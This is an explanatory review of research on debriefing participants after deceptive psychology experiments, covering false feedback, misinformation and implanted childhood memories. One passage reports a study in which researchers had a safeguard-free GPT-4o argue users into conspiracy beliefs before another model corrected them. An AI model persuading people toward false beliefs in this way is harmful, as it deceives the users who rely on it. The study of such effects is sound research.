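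In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read reports about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that there were flammable materials in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the materials to explain the fire. Johnson and Seifert called this the continued influence effect. According to Miketta, the effect occurred when the discredited information provided a cause for events, but not when the story simply mentioned it. Correcting the claim immediately worked no better than correcting it five minutes later.

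A reader who stops believing that flammable materials were present still has to explain the fire. The story's reports of thick smoke and explosions have not been retracted, and flammable materials would explain them. A sensible reader might therefore still mention such materials, so researchers need a comparison group that read the same story without the discredited claim. If the correction succeeded, the other readers' answers would match that group's.

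Greenspan and Loftus note that corrections of news stories tend to work better when they supply an alternative account. Participants in the 1975 experiments who accepted that their scores were invented knew where the scores had come from and had no result left to explain, yet their impressions persisted. The gap left by a correction without an alternative account may explain much of the continued influence effect, but it cannot explain why these impressions persisted.

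### Telling participants that the test was worthless

The 1975 experiments did little to change how researchers reported debriefing. Miketta cites a survey by Sharpe and Faye, who found that only 32 per cent of articles from 2006 and 2007 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* reported a debriefing. McNamara and Woods had found the same percentage for 1971 to 1974.

In 2007, McFarland, Cheam and Buehler reused the suicide-note task. Miketta reports that they replicated the original pattern, in which outcome debriefing failed and process debriefing worked better. They suspected that outcome debriefing failed because of anchoring, since it left participants to guess their real score.

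McFarland and colleagues therefore tried a revised outcome debriefing. The experimenter told participants that the score was false and that the test itself did not measure any underlying ability, so they had no real score to wonder about. This eliminated the effect of the false feedback and worked better than process debriefing. It was also the only debriefing that stopped participants from dwelling on their performance after the study. McFarland and colleagues thought it might suit people who were less willing or able to correct their own impressions, because it required less of them.

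This approach is limited because a researcher who gives false scores on a valid test cannot honestly tell participants that the test measures nothing. Miketta also pointed out that few people care how well they judge suicide notes, and wondered whether the method would work when participants cared about the feedback.

### Threats to self-esteem

Miketta and Friese (2019), in *Debriefed but still troubled?*, tested debriefing in six studies, the first five of which appear in Miketta's thesis. Some participants took what they believed was an intelligence test that predicted academic success. Its 12 word puzzles were so hard that students in a pilot had solved only 6 per cent of them. The experimenter marked the answers with a red pen and seemed surprised by how few were right. These participants, who had solved an average of 1.25 puzzles, then read a fake journal article that gave the student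 average as 7.2. A comparison group tried easier puzzles and received no score.

The first study analysed answers from 89 students at a German university. The revised outcome debriefing told them that the test was not a real intelligence test, that the published average was false and that chance had decided who received the hard puzzles. Everyone ticked a box to confirm that they understood. The debriefing made almost no difference to measured confidence in their own performance. Threatened participants averaged 3.16 without a debriefing and 3.19 with one, while the comparison group averaged 3.54 without and 3.60 with.

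Besides receiving a false score, though, participants had spent four minutes failing at puzzles, and learning that the puzzles were unusually hard did not change that. Miketta and Friese used a different threat in the second, third and fourth studies. Students recorded a video for an online dating exercise, then received ratings, supposedly from two fellow participants, that described them as unlikeable and unattractive. A retraction could remove more of this threat, because the other participants did not exist and nobody had rated the video, but the effects still persisted.

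The fourth and fifth studies compared three remedies. One group read the debriefing, a second heard it from a trained experimenter, and a third read it and then spent eight minutes writing about times they had felt good about helping someone. The table gives average ratings, where higher numbers mean better moods and more favourable opinions of oneself.

| Study and measure | Threat, no debriefing | Threat, written debriefing | Threat, spoken debriefing | Threat, written debriefing and essay | No threat |
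|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dating ratings: mood | 3.30 | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.60 | 3.93 |
| Dating ratings: self-esteem | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.45 | 3.44 | 3.54 |
| Dating ratings: comparison with other students | 4.33 | 4.69 | 4.53 | 4.61 | 4.76 |
| Intelligence test: mood | 3.56 | 3.72 | 3.61 | 3.65 | 4.05 |
| Intelligence test: self-esteem about performance | 3.44 | 3.83 | 3.53 | 3.58 | 3.93 |

Miketta concluded that the remedies had largely failed, because hardly any worked significantly better than no debriefing. That conclusion is too harsh, since the groups averaged fewer than 30 people and the written debriefing closed about four fifths of the gap in two rows. It had no effect in another row, so the results are too erratic to show which remedy was best.

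The effect of debriefing is clearer when the studies are pooled. Among participants who received no debriefing, the threat lowered well-being by 0.65 standard deviations. Threatened participants who had read a debriefing were still 0.55 below the unthreatened group. The written debriefing probably helped a little, since those who had read it were 0.22 above threatened participants who had not yet been debriefed (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.42).

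The published article is more favourable to debriefing than the thesis. In the sixth study, Miketta and Friese tried a long personal debriefing, which reduced the effects more than any other version. In pooled analyses, they also found that every version helped to some extent. Greenspan and Loftus count the long debriefing among the revisions that tend to work better than the standard kind. This is a fair description of the sixth study, but it gives little information about the short debriefings in the first five.

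Miketta and Friese also found emotional effects lasting two weeks or more. In the thesis, 118 people from the intelligence-test study answered a follow-up questionnaire an average of about 43 hours later. Those from the threatened groups gave less favourable answers, averaging 4.48 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.63 for the others. But the questions covered how much they had liked the study, what they thought of the experimenter and how the feedback had made them feel, so people who fully accepted the debriefing could still have given low ratings because they remembered the experience as unpleasant.

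Another experiment in the thesis supports this interpretation. Participants watched distressing film clips without being deceived, and some effects on how they felt remained three weeks later. Lasting discomfort after an experiment is therefore poor evidence that a false belief has survived, although it still matters for the participants' welfare.

### Naming the false detail

Researchers who study memory also mislead participants, and some have checked what happens months later. In *Fool me twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) followed up 630 people six months after an experiment with invented political news stories. Greenspan and Loftus report that people who had taken part and been debriefed were less likely to fall for other fake stories. Silverman and colleagues had found in 1970 that deception made participants warier, which was useful here.

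Greenspan and Loftus tested whether a debriefing could correct specific false details. In their first study, 373 students watched a 45-second video in which a thief stole a wallet while a woman in a grey jacket shouted at the victim. Some then answered leading questions implying that the thief had taken a camera and that the jacket was red. A research assistant later told these students that the study had included misinformation and explained why. About five days after that, 75 per cent of those who had accepted the red jacket still chose it, and 63 per cent of those who had accepted the camera still chose the camera.

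In the second study, of 439 students, some misled participants received no debriefing and others received an enhanced one. The enhanced debriefing explained how memory errors arise and contribute to mistaken eyewitness identifications, and reassured participants that such errors are normal. It identified the false information about the stolen item but did not mention the jacket. Participants took the memory test again about eight days later. The table shows what percentage of the misled participants who had initially accepted the false detail still chose it.

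| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stolen item, which the enhanced debriefing named | 76 | 65 | 18 |
| Jacket colour, which it did not name | 77 | 78 | 74 |

The comparison is persuasive because the same people answered both questions after the same delay. A general explanation of memory errors did almost nothing to correct memories of the jacket. Participants presumably could not tell which of their memories to doubt, and the typical debriefing left them with the same problem. But naming the detail may not be enough alone, because everyone who heard the camera named also received the longer explanation. The 18 per cent figure is also imprecise because it comes from only about 27 people.

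### Political claims and conspiracy theories

A specific correction may be less effective when people already care about the subject. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) repeated two well-known misinformation experiments, one on COVID-19 vaccines and the other on election fraud, with 1,827 people recruited online. They randomly assigned participants to answer questions before or after a standard debriefing, and compared both groups with people who saw harmless content.

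Vaccine misinformation raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points before the debriefing. Among people who answered after it, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in the comparison group. The difference of 5.9 points had a standard error of 3.6, so the debriefing may have helped considerably or hardly at all. The election result was less clear because the election misinformation had no reliable effect on the full sample. Clayton and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted after the debriefing only among Republicans.

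Standard debriefings worked more consistently in another experiment, which tested 1,739 people on non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. Clayton and colleagues suggest a possible reason, that people rarely hold strong views on such matters before the study. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the claims they used and the sources from which they recruited participants.

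Their improved debriefing gave participants a detailed fact-check soon after they saw the false content. Participants then had to click a button affirming that they had seen false information for the research, next to a sentence rejecting the particular claim. In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this made participants' beliefs more accurate by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

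Clayton and colleagues did not measure beliefs again later, and they acknowledge that the change may not have been sincere or lasting. A person who has just clicked "I affirm" may hesitate to contradict herself on the next page. The experiments also could not separate the effect of the fact-check from that of the affirmation. In an earlier test, debriefing people sooner had helped only Democrats, so speed was probably not the main cause of the change.

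Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a more personal correction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model. The first of four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When the researchers instructed the model to argue for the theory, belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale.

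The misled participants then read that the model might have used false information, and affirmed that they understood. Next, they had a second conversation with another model, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, which used the standard version of GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

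The rebuttal removed bad evidence, as an outcome debriefing does, but it also gave participants new reasons to reject the theory. Belief could therefore fall below its starting level even if the false arguments still had some influence. In the first experiment, participants who had heard only arguments against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about twice as far as those whom the model had first misled. The two groups had different conversations, so the gap may have other causes. Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the correction and studied only people who had begun undecided.

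### An invented childhood event

In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) tested a debriefing on beliefs that participants had developed over weeks. They gave 123 people descriptions of four childhood events, supposedly all from a relative, usually the participant's mother. Three were real. The researchers had invented the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping centre at about age five, and had added real details about the family's shopping trips. During two video calls a week or two apart, interviewers encouraged participants to remember more.

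At the end of the second call, 17 people (13.8 per cent) said they remembered getting lost, and another 64 (52 per cent) did not remember it but believed it had happened. The interviewer then revealed that one event was false and asked participants to guess which. She explained that the researchers, not the relative, had made up the shopping-centre story, and described how memories can become distorted. Immediately afterwards, eight people (6.8 per cent) believed the event had happened and 13 (11 per cent) said they remembered it. Among the 101 who answered a survey sent three days later, 8 per cent believed it and 6 per cent remembered it.

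The fall in belief was larger than these percentages show, because before the debriefing Greene and colleagues asked about belief only if a participant reported no memory. The 52 per cent therefore leaves out people who both remembered the event and believed it had happened. After the debriefing, most of those who still reported a memory no longer believed the event had happened. One participant who still believed it explained, "It's the type of thing that would have happened," which is much like the firefighter students' reasoning.

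Greene and colleagues did not compare their debriefing with another, so they could not tell which part of it worked. Some of the participants who still believed they had been lost may have been right, since many children get lost and a mother may forget it or confuse one child with another. Four of the eight believers thought their relative was mistaken, and none accused the relative or the researchers of lying.

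A less direct approach had worked less well in a 2021 study by Oeberst and colleagues, which Greene and colleagues describe. After several highly suggestive interviews, 56 per cent of participants had false memories of childhood events. The researchers then explained that memories can come from photographs or family stories, and that people partly reconstruct what they remember. The share of participants with false memories fell to 23 per cent, but about 60 per cent still accepted that the events had happened. A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter still accepted or remembered them.

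### Why the results differ

Of the factors that might affect how well a debriefing works, its content has the strongest evidence. Greenspan and Loftus changed what participants learned about one detail but not the other, while Clayton and colleagues randomly assigned people to different debriefings about the same kind of claim. In both cases, the more specific correction worked much better. But a lack of specificity cannot explain the original result, because the 1975 experimenter told participants exactly which score was false.

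The difference may depend on whether participants had drawn further conclusions from the false information. A student who learns that the thief did not take a camera has little else to revise. A participant who has drawn a conclusion about herself from a low score may keep that conclusion after she stops believing the score, as the attribution account predicts. McFarland and colleagues succeeded when they also addressed that conclusion by telling participants that the test could not reveal an ability. Most people in Greene and colleagues' study had probably concluded little from having once been lost in a shop, which may have made it easier to stop believing in the event.

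None of these studies compared the two kinds of belief directly, with the same debriefing and delay. Greene and colleagues used an ordinary childhood event and note that a traumatic one might be harder to retract.

Delay explains less than one might expect. The correction about the stolen item held for about eight days, and belief in the shopping-centre event hardly changed over three days. False memories of that event became less common in that time, perhaps because participants needed time to reconsider what they had described to the interviewer. Whether the two largest corrections of political and conspiracy beliefs last is untested, because Clayton and colleagues and Costello and colleagues took their final measurements in the same session.
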